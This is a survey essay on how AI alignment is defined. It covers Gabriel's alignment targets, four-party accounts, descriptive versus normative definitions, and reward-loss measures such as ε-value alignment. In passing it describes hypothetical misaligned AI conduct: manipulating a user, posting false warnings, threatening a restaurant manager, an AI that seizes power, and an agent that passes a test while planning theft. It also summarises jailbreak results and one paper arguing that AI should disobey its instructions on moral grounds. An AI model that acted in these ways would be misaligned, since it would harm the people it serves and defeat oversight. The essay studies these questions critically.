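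Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't check some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that reward functions have gaps for parallel reasons, because designers can't foresee everything, engineering is expensive, and no one knows how to implement some rewards. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible response to every possible prompt.

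They conclude that measuring one part of a job better can make the whole job go worse. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect to teach creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be the better contract. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car may need to weaken its reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it still lets other drivers merge.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their main proposal on how people handle gaps in contracts. A robot that earns rewards only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover with the same contract will walk around it, because law, custom, fear of losing work and the mover's own sense of shame all add terms that nobody wrote down. Designers can't solve this by adding a rule against knocking over vases, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.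 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and treat that as a penalty.

They call an AI system misaligned when it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, including bystanders as well as designers and users. This is close to LaCroix's objectives axis, but their remedy also offers a better way to deal with outsiders. If the vase belongs to a neighbour, the mover can owe the neighbour some care even if the neighbour isn't a principal. The approach does little to address the death of the child in the mine, which didn't result from any robot's reward function. It also needs a community whose members condemn roughly the same things, which may not be true of the police force and the residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood.

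## Gabriel's account of what AI should be aligned with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) assumes that people will continue to disagree about right and wrong, and asks what AI should be aligned with in that case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead rely on a community's shared judgments. Gabriel works at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Later authors who need a list of possible alignment targets tend to use Gabriel's.

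### The technical question and the normative one

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical question (how to encode values or principles in a system) and a normative one (which to encode, if any), a division that LaCroix criticised. He spends most of his paper on how to answer the normative question, and he doesn't think engineers can settle the technical one first.

Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the view that engineers can develop a general method of alignment now and load whatever values people like later. He doubts it because reinforcement learning seems to suit some moral theories better than others. An agent that learns by maximising its total reward over time already resembles a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Theories based on rights are harder to build into such an agent, because a right is supposed to hold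 even when violating it would do more good overall. An optimiser will violate the right in those cases unless someone has specified the constraint completely in advance. Other theories require an agent to understand what counts as a reason, which Gabriel thought was well beyond most systems in 2020.

That last point is weaker now that language models discuss reasons fluently and developers write principles for them in ordinary English. But training still pushes a model towards whatever scores well, so the model may respect a right only approximately.

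The technical question also depends on the normative one. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing principles by having machines infer people's values from their behaviour. Gabriel replies that someone still has to choose which people the machine learns from. If it imitates a moral expert, engineers must first identify one. If it learns from a large body of human behaviour, they must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths. People can be mistaken, so their behaviour can't settle what they ought to do.

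### One request, six targets

Gabriel discusses six things an AI could be aligned with. If a nurse asked an AI assistant to get her the cheapest flat within ten miles of her hospital, the assistant would do something different depending on which one it was aligned with.

If the assistant is aligned with her **instructions**, it does what she told it to do. It signs the lease on the cheapest flat within ten miles, even though the flat is across an estuary and ninety minutes away by road. One of Gabriel's own examples is an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

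An assistant aligned with the nurse's **expressed intentions** does what she meant, so it looks for a flat she can get to work from. This is a hard technical problem because working out what someone means can require a good model of their language, customs and institutions. Leike and colleagues also chose this target. Gabriel thinks it leaves two difficulties. People can intend foolish or harmful things, and their intentions don't cover everything. For example, good flats go within minutes while the nurse is busy on a ward, and she hasn't decided whether to accept a short lease or lose the flat.

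Her **revealed preferences**, meaning what her behaviour shows she prefers, can fill that gap because the assistant can consult her past choices at any time. Suppose she has rented three damp basements in a row. Perhaps she likes basements, cares only about the rent, or never had another offer. Many reward functions fit the same record, so the assistant has to assume something about how rationally she chooses before it can infer what she wants. Even a correct inference may serve her badly. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little often come to accept little. The nurse may have stopped hoping for a dry flat, and then an assistant that learned from her choices would keep finding her basements.

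Her **informed preferences** are what she would want if she were rational and informed. She would then know that the damp was aggravating her asthma and ask for something better. But the assistant would be following preferences that nobody has observed, and being well informed doesn't give people good aims. If she wants the flat above her former husband's so that she can keep him awake at night, she may still want it after learning everything about the building. Gabriel takes this point from David Hume, who thought that perfect reasoning was compatible with any goal.

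Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. They sketch a theory of idealised observers and an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer. If the idealisation adds only knowledge and logic, the nurse may still be spiteful. Adding impartiality removes her spite, but the assistant then follows a moral standard more than it follows her.

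The fifth target is her **interests**, or what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people largely agree on the core of this, which includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. A feud with a neighbour does her no good, so the assistant looks for somewhere dry and quiet instead. However, it might also lie about her salary on the application, because getting the flat is in her interest. Gabriel points out that stealing may also be in someone's interest, and that this doesn't entitle them to steal. This target also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether to count animals and people not yet born.

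An assistant aligned with **values** does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". It would look for the flat the nurse wants, but it wouldn't lie to get it. Gabriel prefers this target, partly because it can include the others. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. He doesn't have to settle whether moral facts exist, since in practice engineers can align a system only with people's beliefs about value, and those beliefs differ. Some people think a scarce flat should go to whoever asked first, others to whoever needs it most or will pay most.

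### From the true morality to fair principles

How much of this disagreement has to be resolved depends on how ambitious alignment is meant to be. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception, which involves tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which involves aligning AI with the correct or best scheme of human values for a whole society or the whole world. A minimalist could be content with an assistant that finds the nurse a habitable flat without committing fraud. Gabriel thinks we may eventually need more, because a system can be safe and reliable but still far from what is best.

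Gabriel gives two reasons not to look for the true moral theory and program it into machines, as a maximalist might be expected to do. First, no existing theory is likely to be the whole truth, since each of the main candidates gives strongly counterintuitive answers in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even if someone did find the true theory, building it into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel follows the political philosopher John Rawls in thinking that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live, whatever the evidence and arguments.

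Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than trying to identify the true ones. He writes that the problem is "political not metaphysical". The maximalist's "best" scheme of values then becomes something like the one its supporters can best justify to people who disagree with them.

### Three ways to choose principles

The first way is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's leading candidate is human rights. One person might support them because they believe human life is sacred, another because these rights have a good record of promoting welfare. The most widely supported rights are those against being harmed, but they don't help decide which of two honest applicants should get a flat. A right to housing would give more guidance, but fewer people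 accept it. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of software.

Gabriel also considers ethics codes for AI. A review of 84 of them found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the codes differ on what these words require. Companies wrote more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. He concludes that it may be too early to talk of a consensus.

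The second way is to ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's device for making a choice impartial. Behind it, people don't know their position in society or their moral beliefs. In the housing case, they wouldn't know whether they were the nurse, the landlord or a family that also wanted the flat. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and leaves room for human control. More tentatively, he expects them to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and perhaps to insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

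Gabriel later helped to test part of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who didn't know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that favoured the worst-off, and to endorse those principles on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. This is good evidence that the veil changes what people choose, but the studies can't fully reproduce Rawls's thought experiment because participants still know their own moral beliefs.

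Social choice, the third way, combines people's views as they are, but every method of doing this has serious faults.

- The first member ranks the rules: first come, greatest need, highest bid.
- The second ranks them: greatest need, highest bid, first come.
- The third ranks them: highest bid, first come, greatest need.

Majority voting can produce a circular ranking even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. For example, a majority of a committee may prefer first come to greatest need, greatest need to highest bid, and highest bid to first come. The Marquis de Condorcet found this problem in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow and others have since proved that every rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild. Gabriel is therefore more hopeful about a democratic approach, in which people discuss principles before they vote on them.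 Voting can also give the principles legitimacy, in that people have endorsed them and so have more reason to regard them as binding.

Gabriel thinks the three approaches could be combined. He also wants any process for choosing principles to allow for widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing so too. This seems to conflict with the rest of his account, because if fair principles are ones that people widely endorse, an AI system aligned with them will reproduce any mistake that nearly everyone makes.

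### From one user to four parties

Gabriel's six targets concern one person and one machine, and he considers groups only when he discusses how to choose principles. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) make society part of the goal by calling for "social value alignment", in which AI systems embody principles that the people they affect widely endorse. By this standard, a biased parole algorithm is misaligned even if it does exactly what the court that bought it intended.

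They also argue for including those people in the discussion because people have a right to influence technologies that deeply affect them, and because no one person has the whole truth. But they don't think polling is enough. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked millions of people about the trade-offs a self-driving car might face, and respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. Gabriel and Ghazavi use this to show that a view can be popular and still hard to justify. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel was more specific about what justice demands. He argued that where egalitarian norms apply to an AI system, its use has to be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

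The next version came in a long report on AI systems that plan and act for a user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, include a chapter by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. Applied to the nurse's flat, the eight failures might look like this:

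| Who gains | Who loses | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It talks her into a bad flat so that it can complete the task |
| Assistant | Society | It posts false warnings about a building to drive off other applicants and finish sooner |
| User | Society | It reserves forty flats in her name while she makes up her mind |
| Developer | User | It steers her towards landlords who pay the developer a commission |
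| Developer | Society | The developer sells its data to landlords, who use it to raise rents across the city |
| Society | User | It hides private flats from her because the city wants nurses in hospital housing |
| Nobody | User | A software fault loses her deposit |
| Nobody | Society | A software fault floods the housing office with false complaints |

The account involves an assistant, a user, a developer, and society, but only the user and society can be wronged by misalignment. Gabriel and Keeling explain that strong privacy protections might deprive a developer of valuable data, but the assistant could still be value-aligned even if it weren't commercially viable. They also assume that the assistant has no moral standing, so frustrating its goals doesn't matter in itself.

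The chapter also revises what it means to serve a user, proposing that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them at their request and in the way they expect. This combines the earlier targets of intentions and interests. Gabriel and Keeling include the user's request because an assistant that promoted the nurse's objective interests whether or not she asked might run her life very well but leave her little say in it.

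The definition depends heavily on the word "disproportionately". The assistant should favour the nurse somewhat, since it works for her. Reserving two flats for an afternoon may be acceptable, but reserving forty isn't. Gabriel and Keeling say intuition will often be enough to spot a clear failure. For a deeper answer, they appeal to principles that emerge from fair social deliberation, as Gabriel did in 2020.

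Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should be aligned with such principles, and call the result "the fair treatment of claims". They argue against two popular alternatives: aligning AI with human intentions, and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They object that both are incomplete when a system affects several people. For example, an honest answer about why the last tenant left might reveal that tenant's illness, and "be honest" and "be harmless" don't settle whether to give it. Gabriel had earlier criticised intentions mainly because following them can lead to bad results. He and Keeling now add that both standards have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. Even if the assistant happened to treat the other family well, its developer would still owe them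 a justification they could accept.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes up the part of this account that concerns the relationship between developer and user. It borrows the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that the law imposes on people in positions of trust. This test is easier to apply than proportionality. For example, a developer would clearly breach the duty of loyalty if it secretly took commissions from landlords whose flats its assistant recommended. But the test doesn't protect third parties, such as another family that wanted the same flat.

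*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* follows the philosopher John Broome in arguing that fairness requires people to respect claims in proportion to their strength, and it recommends building some randomness into automated decisions. If the nurse's claim were twice as strong as the family's, a weighted lottery would give her two chances in three and the family one in three. A strict ranking would give her the flat every time, and if every letting agency used the same ranking, the family might never get a flat.

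### Who chooses the procedure

The main objection is that people who disagree about principles will also disagree about how to choose them. Gabriel raised it himself in 2020, when he noted that questions about who votes, where and by what method bring a "prospect of regress". The answers can affect which principle is chosen. In the committee of three, for example, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. If the committee starts with first come against greatest need, and then puts the winner against highest bid, highest bid wins. If it starts with highest bid against first come, and then puts the winner against greatest need, greatest need wins. Gabriel's three approaches are also not neutral, since they all start from the conviction that people are free and equal, which some people reject.

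Gabriel, drawing on Sen, replies that no perfect procedure exists and that designing a decent one is an art. People can still compare the proposals, argue about them and support the ones that hold up best. This seems right, though incomplete. People who lose an election usually accept the result even if they would have designed the voting system differently, so a procedure can be useful without everyone thinking it ideal. But elections take place within countries that already have courts, parliaments and an agreed list of voters, and no such institutions exist for an AI system that people use all over the world. Meanwhile, developers choose many of the principles privately, as Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge in their 2024 chapter.

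People can also disagree about how to apply a principle they all accept. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine their own application. Everyone might agree that a flat should go to whoever needs it most and still disagree about whether that means a nurse with asthma or a family of four. Razeghi points to evidence that in a substantial share of the preference judgments used to train AI, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. This makes it doubtful that any fair process could produce the complete set of principles that Gabriel and Keeling hope for.

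*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests putting less effort into involving the public in training AI and more into making AI answerable to the people it makes decisions about. The paper's model for this is unelected officials, such as public health officers. People generally accept these officers' decisions, partly because elected bodies oversee them and partly because the officers can give reasons that others can challenge. Under such a system, the family that lost the flat could demand an explanation and appeal. Someone would still have to decide how appeals worked, so the regress would remain, but the family could contest a bad decision without waiting for agreement on the right principles.

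## Whether "aligned" describes a match or sets a moral standard

Suppose an AI assistant writes letters for a man who sells pensioners shares in a gold mine that doesn't exist. The assistant keeps accurate accounts for him, asks when it is unsure what he wants, and never works against him. It is aligned under Christiano's definition because it is trying to do what its operator wants, but Gabriel and Keeling would call it misaligned because it serves its user at other people's expense.

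A descriptive definition of alignment refers to a match between a system and some stated target, whatever the target is worth. If the definition is normative, calling a system aligned implies that it does what it ought to do. *Truthful AI* (2021) uses a descriptive definition and accepts that an AI system could be aligned with a principal who wants to deceive other people. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an entry for the explanatory website Arbital, described the problem normatively, as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". That description excludes a system that helps a swindler. But the entry also explains the word by comparing AI to a rocket, which someone has to point in a particular direction. This comparison suits the descriptive definition better, because a rocket can be aimed accurately at a bad target.

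### The case for each definition

The descriptive definition is easier to test. People who disagree about ethics can still compare the man's instructions with the letters and agree on whether the assistant did what he wanted. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) similarly argues for keeping moral judgment out of the word "safe". Baum imagines terrorists shutting down essential services with CritIs, an AI system built to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. He defines safety as robustness against harmful malfunctions, so CritIs, which never malfunctions, may be perfectly safe. He doesn't require a safe system to have permissible goals, because the word would then depend on a moral standard. In another of his cases, two countries fight a war purely for economic gain, using robots that keep strictly to the laws of war. An inspector can certify that the robots follow those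 laws without approving of the war.

The case for the normative definition is that people want aligned AI because they expect it to do good, or at least not to do harm. If "aligned" also describes an assistant that helps a swindler, the word doesn't name what they wanted. Ordinary usage partly supports this view. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), alignment training will often lead an AI system to refuse a principal with malicious intent, and few engineers would say that the refusal made it less aligned. A defender of the descriptive definition can reply that the system is matching its developer's wishes instead of its user's. That explains the refusal, but it also implies that an assistant trained by a crooked developer to swindle people would be aligned when it did so.

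*Follow the Norm* (2026) points out that a system can follow a norm and still do harm, for instance by being so rigidly honest that it discloses private information. A system can also break a norm and do good, as the swindler's assistant would if it broke the norm of loyalty by reporting him. The paper reserves "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from the norm, causes harm and comes with a self-interested justification. By this definition, an assistant that reports the swindler is not misaligned, but if loyalty is the norm, neither is one that keeps writing his letters.

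### Why aligned AI may be easier to misuse

A normative definition can make it hard to describe how aligned AI could be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. Under their narrow technical definition, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system with these abilities might take power from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Anyone who reserves "aligned" for systems that do what they ought to do can't describe the second case as a danger from aligned AI.

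Some philosophers think this danger follows from the definition alone, because a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. The system gives no weight to anyone outside the group whose goals it shares, but if that group includes every being whose interests count morally, nobody is left out. (They call this group the "alignment target", a phrase that other authors use for what a system should conform to, such as instructions or values.) This answers the argument as stated, but the swindler and the pensioners can't both get what they want, so someone still has to make a moral decision about whose goals give way.

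Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's practical argument is more persuasive. Alignment techniques make a system's behaviour predictable and useful, and a criminal needs both. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it a better source of dangerous information. Training it to be harmless counters this, but users keep finding ways around that training, and designers can retrain the model to remove it. They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its principal's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it adapts as those goals change. If the swindler switched from gold mines to fake charities, a dynamically aligned assistant would start helping him with the charities.

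They call their conclusion speculative, since it concerns systems that don't yet exist and covers only a few of the available techniques. They don't recommend leaving AI misaligned. They favour measures that reduce both dangers, such as risk assessments by outsiders before a system's release and research on making good behaviour harder to dislodge.

### A family without its shopping

If loyalty to a user is not enough, one might ask for AI that does what is morally right. Baum imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, flaming letters in the sky confirm it, and engineers build it into every AI system. The Jones family sends one of these systems to do the weekly shopping, but it never comes back because it has gone to build wells and weave mosquito nets. According to the theory, a machine with no moral standing of its own should help those in greatest need before it runs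 errands for the fairly well off.

Baum uses the story to argue that moral agreement wouldn't end the alignment problem, because a system is also expected to follow its users' intentions, social customs and the law. A morally faultless assistant might still bring carrots when the family wanted crackers, or stare at birds while someone was talking to it. It might also assassinate a tyrant, which would be illegal even if morally justified.

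One could object that the story depends on an unusually demanding moral theory. Baum suggests that people may be allowed to keep some of their resources, in which case the Joneses could presumably have their groceries under a correct theory. The crackers better illustrate why an assistant needs to know what the family wants as well as what is right, because hardly any moral theory applies to them.

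*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI system that discovered objective moral laws and found that they contradicted its instructions would be morally obliged to disobey. On this view, the missing shopping assistant might be a success, but the Joneses could not tell it from a broken machine or a thief unless they already knew the moral truth.

### Judging with hindsight

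Some authors use "misalignment" for a departure from a specified target, and others use it for behaviour that turns out to be harmful. Großmann, who requires a target fixed in advance, wants to keep these uses separate, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. Courts in negligence cases can also be tempted to judge an act by its outcome, though they are supposed to judge it by what someone could have known at the time.

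A test of consequences also has no natural end date, which was the problem with judging the transformer invented in 2000. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. A new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, which makes the earlier help dangerous.

This is a good argument against defining alignment by outcomes, but it doesn't rule out moral standards. "Don't help anyone cheat people out of their savings" is a moral rule, and an engineer can write it down before testing the swindler's assistant. Yudkowsky's wording can also be read in a way that avoids the objection, since running a system can be a good idea given what people know and still end badly. The objection applies more strongly to the entry's other phrase, which requires that running the system "produces good outcomes".

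A fixed target can become outdated because AI systems can change the values by which people later judge them, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. A system that failed to meet the target at its release could then meet the new one, partly because it had helped to change it. Testers who keep the old target may be enforcing values that nobody holds any longer, but if they update it, the system has influenced its own test. Probably the best they can do is record which version of the target they used and ask what part the system played in changing it.

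### Behaving well and understanding why

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that matching behaviour is enough for alignment. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) defines the problem by behaviour to avoid saying what it would mean for a language model to have moral values. On his definition, a model's outputs should conform to suitable norms, and he accepts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) as a reasonable minimum. Choosing those norms requires a normative judgement, but whether the outputs conform to them is a descriptive question.

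Millière then argues that models conform to these norms only shallowly. If the swindler says he needs the letters for a course on preventing fraud, he sets helpfulness against harmlessness. A person can weigh the two norms, but Millière argues that training mostly gives a model separate habits, so a clever prompt can strengthen one until it overrides another. He found that DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, was still vulnerable. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o1 failed to resist 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. These were early reasoning models, and Millière saw promise in newer training that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. His argument supports Gabriel and Keeling's complaint that these norms leave conflicts unsettled.

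Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, would call most of this weak alignment, in which a system behaves acceptably without understanding the values at stake. A system can protect privacy this way if someone gives it a list of the data it mustn't disclose, but nobody can write such a list for dignity. Strong alignment requires a system to understand human values, reason about people's intentions, and represent the causal effects of actions.

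Khamassi and colleagues tested three chatbots with stories that put a value at risk without mentioning it. In one, a wealthy family on a picnic is missing a canopy pole, so its two servants are to take turns holding up the corner, and the chatbot is asked how often they should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed timetables, such as swapping every 15 to 30 minutes, although both could explain why Kant thought it wrong to use a person merely as a means. Gemini's answers varied. It once refused because people shouldn't do physical work while others relax, a reason that would also rule out serving in a restaurant. It later proposed a timetable, and on a third attempt it objected that the request threatened the servants' dignity. Across four such stories and three chatbots, the researchers recorded one success, two mixed results and nine failures.

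These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The canopy story is also a debatable test, because plenty of people would consider holding a pole dull but no worse than serving the drinks. A chatbot could understand dignity and still disagree with the researchers about this picnic. The inconsistency in Gemini's answers is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

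*The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that compliance alone doesn't make a system aligned; the system must also respond to moral reasons through a process of its own. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether one can apply this distinction to a given system. Understanding isn't enough to make a system moral either. Khamassi and colleagues acknowledge that a system could meet all three of their conditions and still rank values differently from us or intend to do wrong.

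### Finishing the sentence

A middle position is that "aligned" is always short for "aligned with" something, and that authors should say what. Baum gives the most exact version. He first names an aim, such as ethics, law or the user's intent, and then a particular standard for that aim, such as utilitarianism for ethics. A system is more aligned in that respect when more of its behaviour in the relevant situations is consistent with the standard. The swindler's assistant is then aligned with its user's intent and misaligned with the law, without contradiction.

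Baum also asks whether a claim of alignment covers the result or the method, and who is judging. In his example, Peter asks his assistant, Adam, to book a restaurant table, and Adam gets one by threatening the shift manager. If Peter approves, Adam is aligned with him in both result and method, but society can still condemn the threat. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit draw a simpler distinction between direct and social goals for AI systems. Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to state what their alignment target is, how they measured the match, and why they chose that target.

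This works well for reporting what a system does, but Baum's measure counts the proportion of behaviour that meets the standard and ignores how bad the exceptions are. If an assistant sends 999 lawful letters and one that cheats someone out of their house, 99.9% of its letters comply with the law. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a very closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable, even when the target is what people morally ought to do. They compare the problem to building a playground, where children will inevitably fall, so the designers keep the heights low and the ground soft. They want the remaining risks to be limited and justified, and the assessment of those risks to stay open to revision.

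Naming the target also leaves unclear what is being aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as the target. Some mean a system's ability to carry out tasks reliably, while others mean the visible behaviour of a fine-tuned language model. Two teams could both write "aligned with the user's intent" and test quite different things.

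The middle position leaves open whether anyone should build the swindler's assistant, and defenders of a normative definition will object that this is the question they care about. But the position lets people ask it directly, as a question about which targets a system ought to have. Baum hopes that systems might eventually be aligned "all things considered", with ethics, law, safety and the user's intent weighed together. He concedes that these can conflict, in which case no system could satisfy them all perfectly, and someone would have to decide which to prioritize.

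## Definitions that measure lost reward

Anyone who follows Baum's advice has to name a target and say how to measure how well a machine matches it. Researchers in reward learning, who study how machines can infer what people want from people's behavior, had already proposed using a person's reward function as the target and measuring misalignment by how much reward the person loses by relying on the machine.

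### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Stuart Russell co-wrote the paper, and his textbook with Norvig describes the same idea under the name "assistance games".

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, has a machine watch someone and work out which reward function would make their behaviour the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with using it for alignment. First, the machine may adopt the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to help the person get it. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot, and a person who wanted its help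 would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee was.

They therefore treat alignment as a game between a human and a robot, with these elements:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible values for θ, which stands for what the human cares about, and a reward function that uses θ to score each step
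- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value. At each step both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. Success means choosing the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, so it depends on both the human and the robot.

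In the paper's main example, the human and the robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. The human's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would conclude that staples are much better and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human's best strategy is therefore to make one of each, giving up 0.02 at first to teach the robot which choice will raise the total by 4.08.

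Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when simulated humans taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid. They measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing the true reward function. The robot had less regret after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that earned as much reward as possible.

The best pair of policies depends on both players agreeing on a strategy in advance, which is infeasible with real people, according to the paper itself. The definition also describes ideal teamwork without specifying how far short of it a robot may fall. It has still been influential. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and noted that some authors see value alignment as coordinating objective functions, a view they trace to this paper.

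### How much reward a policy may lose

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a kind of driving test that a person could give to any robot. A test needs a pass mark, and they supplied one. Given a reward function R, a policy π′ is ε-value aligned in environment E if and only if

`V*_R(s) − V^π′_R(s) ≤ ε, for all s ∈ S`

Here R is the human's reward function and S is the set of all states in the environment. `V^π′_R(s)` is the expected total discounted reward, under R, if the robot starts in state s and follows π′. `V*_R(s)` is the highest expected total that any policy could achieve from the same state. The difference is the human's loss, and ε (epsilon) is the largest loss the tester will accept. If ε is zero, the alignment is exact.

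Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to the laboratory. An immediate delivery would be worth 100 to the doctor who ordered the test, and γ is 0.9 per minute, so a delivery that takes two minutes is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81. The robot has more information about some parts of the building than others.

| Starting point | Fastest route | Robot's route | Best value | Robot's value | Loss |
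|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity ward | 1 minute | 1 minute | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Surgical ward | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 |
| Basement clinic | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 81 | 59.0 | 22.0 |

If the loss is smaller everywhere else, the robot is aligned when ε is 25. When ε is 10, the basement makes it misaligned, even if hardly anyone sends samples from there. Unlike Baum's measure, this one accounts for how bad the exceptions are.

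However, the formula averages over what might happen from a given state, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that reduces reward by 1,000 adds only 1 to the loss. The meaning of ε also depends on the units of reward. If the doctor scored a delivery as 1,000 instead of 100, every loss would be ten times larger, and the same robot would fail at an ε of 25.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

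Suppose a second robot gets no reward for deliveries but loses 1 point for every minute it spends outside the laboratory. It takes the fastest route wherever it starts, so the doctor loses nothing and the robot is exactly aligned, although its reward function is very different from hers. Brown and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions can produce the same best policy. For a rational robot, meaning one that always maximises its own reward function, they show that alignment is exact if every policy that is best under the robot's function is also best under the human's. A robot whose reward is always zero doesn't meet this condition. It might take the fastest route, but it would get the same reward for driving the samples round the car park.

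A reward function can be almost the same as the human's and still produce a terrible result. Suppose a third robot's reward function matches the doctor's except for the corridor outside intensive care. The doctor scores a trip through it as −500 because the noise disturbs patients, and the robot scores it as 0. The fastest route from the surgical ward passes through this corridor after one minute, while a quiet route takes three minutes. The robot takes the fastest route, which is worth 81 − 450 = −369 under the doctor's reward function. The quiet route would have been worth 72.9, so the loss is about 442.

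Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot is ε-value aligned if its reward function differs from the human's by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state. With an ε of 25 and a γ of 0.9, the two reward functions can differ by up to 1.25 in any state. If γ is 0.99, the limit falls to 0.125, because future rewards count for more and small losses add up over a longer time.

Alignment can also disappear without any change to the robot's reward function. Suppose engineers fit the second robot with an arm that lets it put samples down. If it drives faster without them, it will leave them on the floor and return to the laboratory. The definition accounts for this because an agent is always aligned or misaligned relative to a specified environment. The maze agent that learned to look for red things is exactly aligned in mazes where only the doors are red, but it may be badly misaligned in a maze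 with blue doors. Similarly, the assistant that plans to rob the safe will pass an alignment test if the test environment leaves out the states in which it knows the combination.

### A driving test for robots

Checking a robot in every state is slow, and impossible when there are infinitely many states. Brown and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the robot is rational and that its rewards, like the human's, are weighted sums of features both of them know. In one of their examples, a robot crosses an island made of coloured squares. The human assigns a reward of 50 to the green goal, −1 to each white square and −50 to each blue water square. Comparing the best action in a state with each worse action gives a condition that the robot's weights should meet. Many of these conditions repeat one another, so a program can discard most of them.

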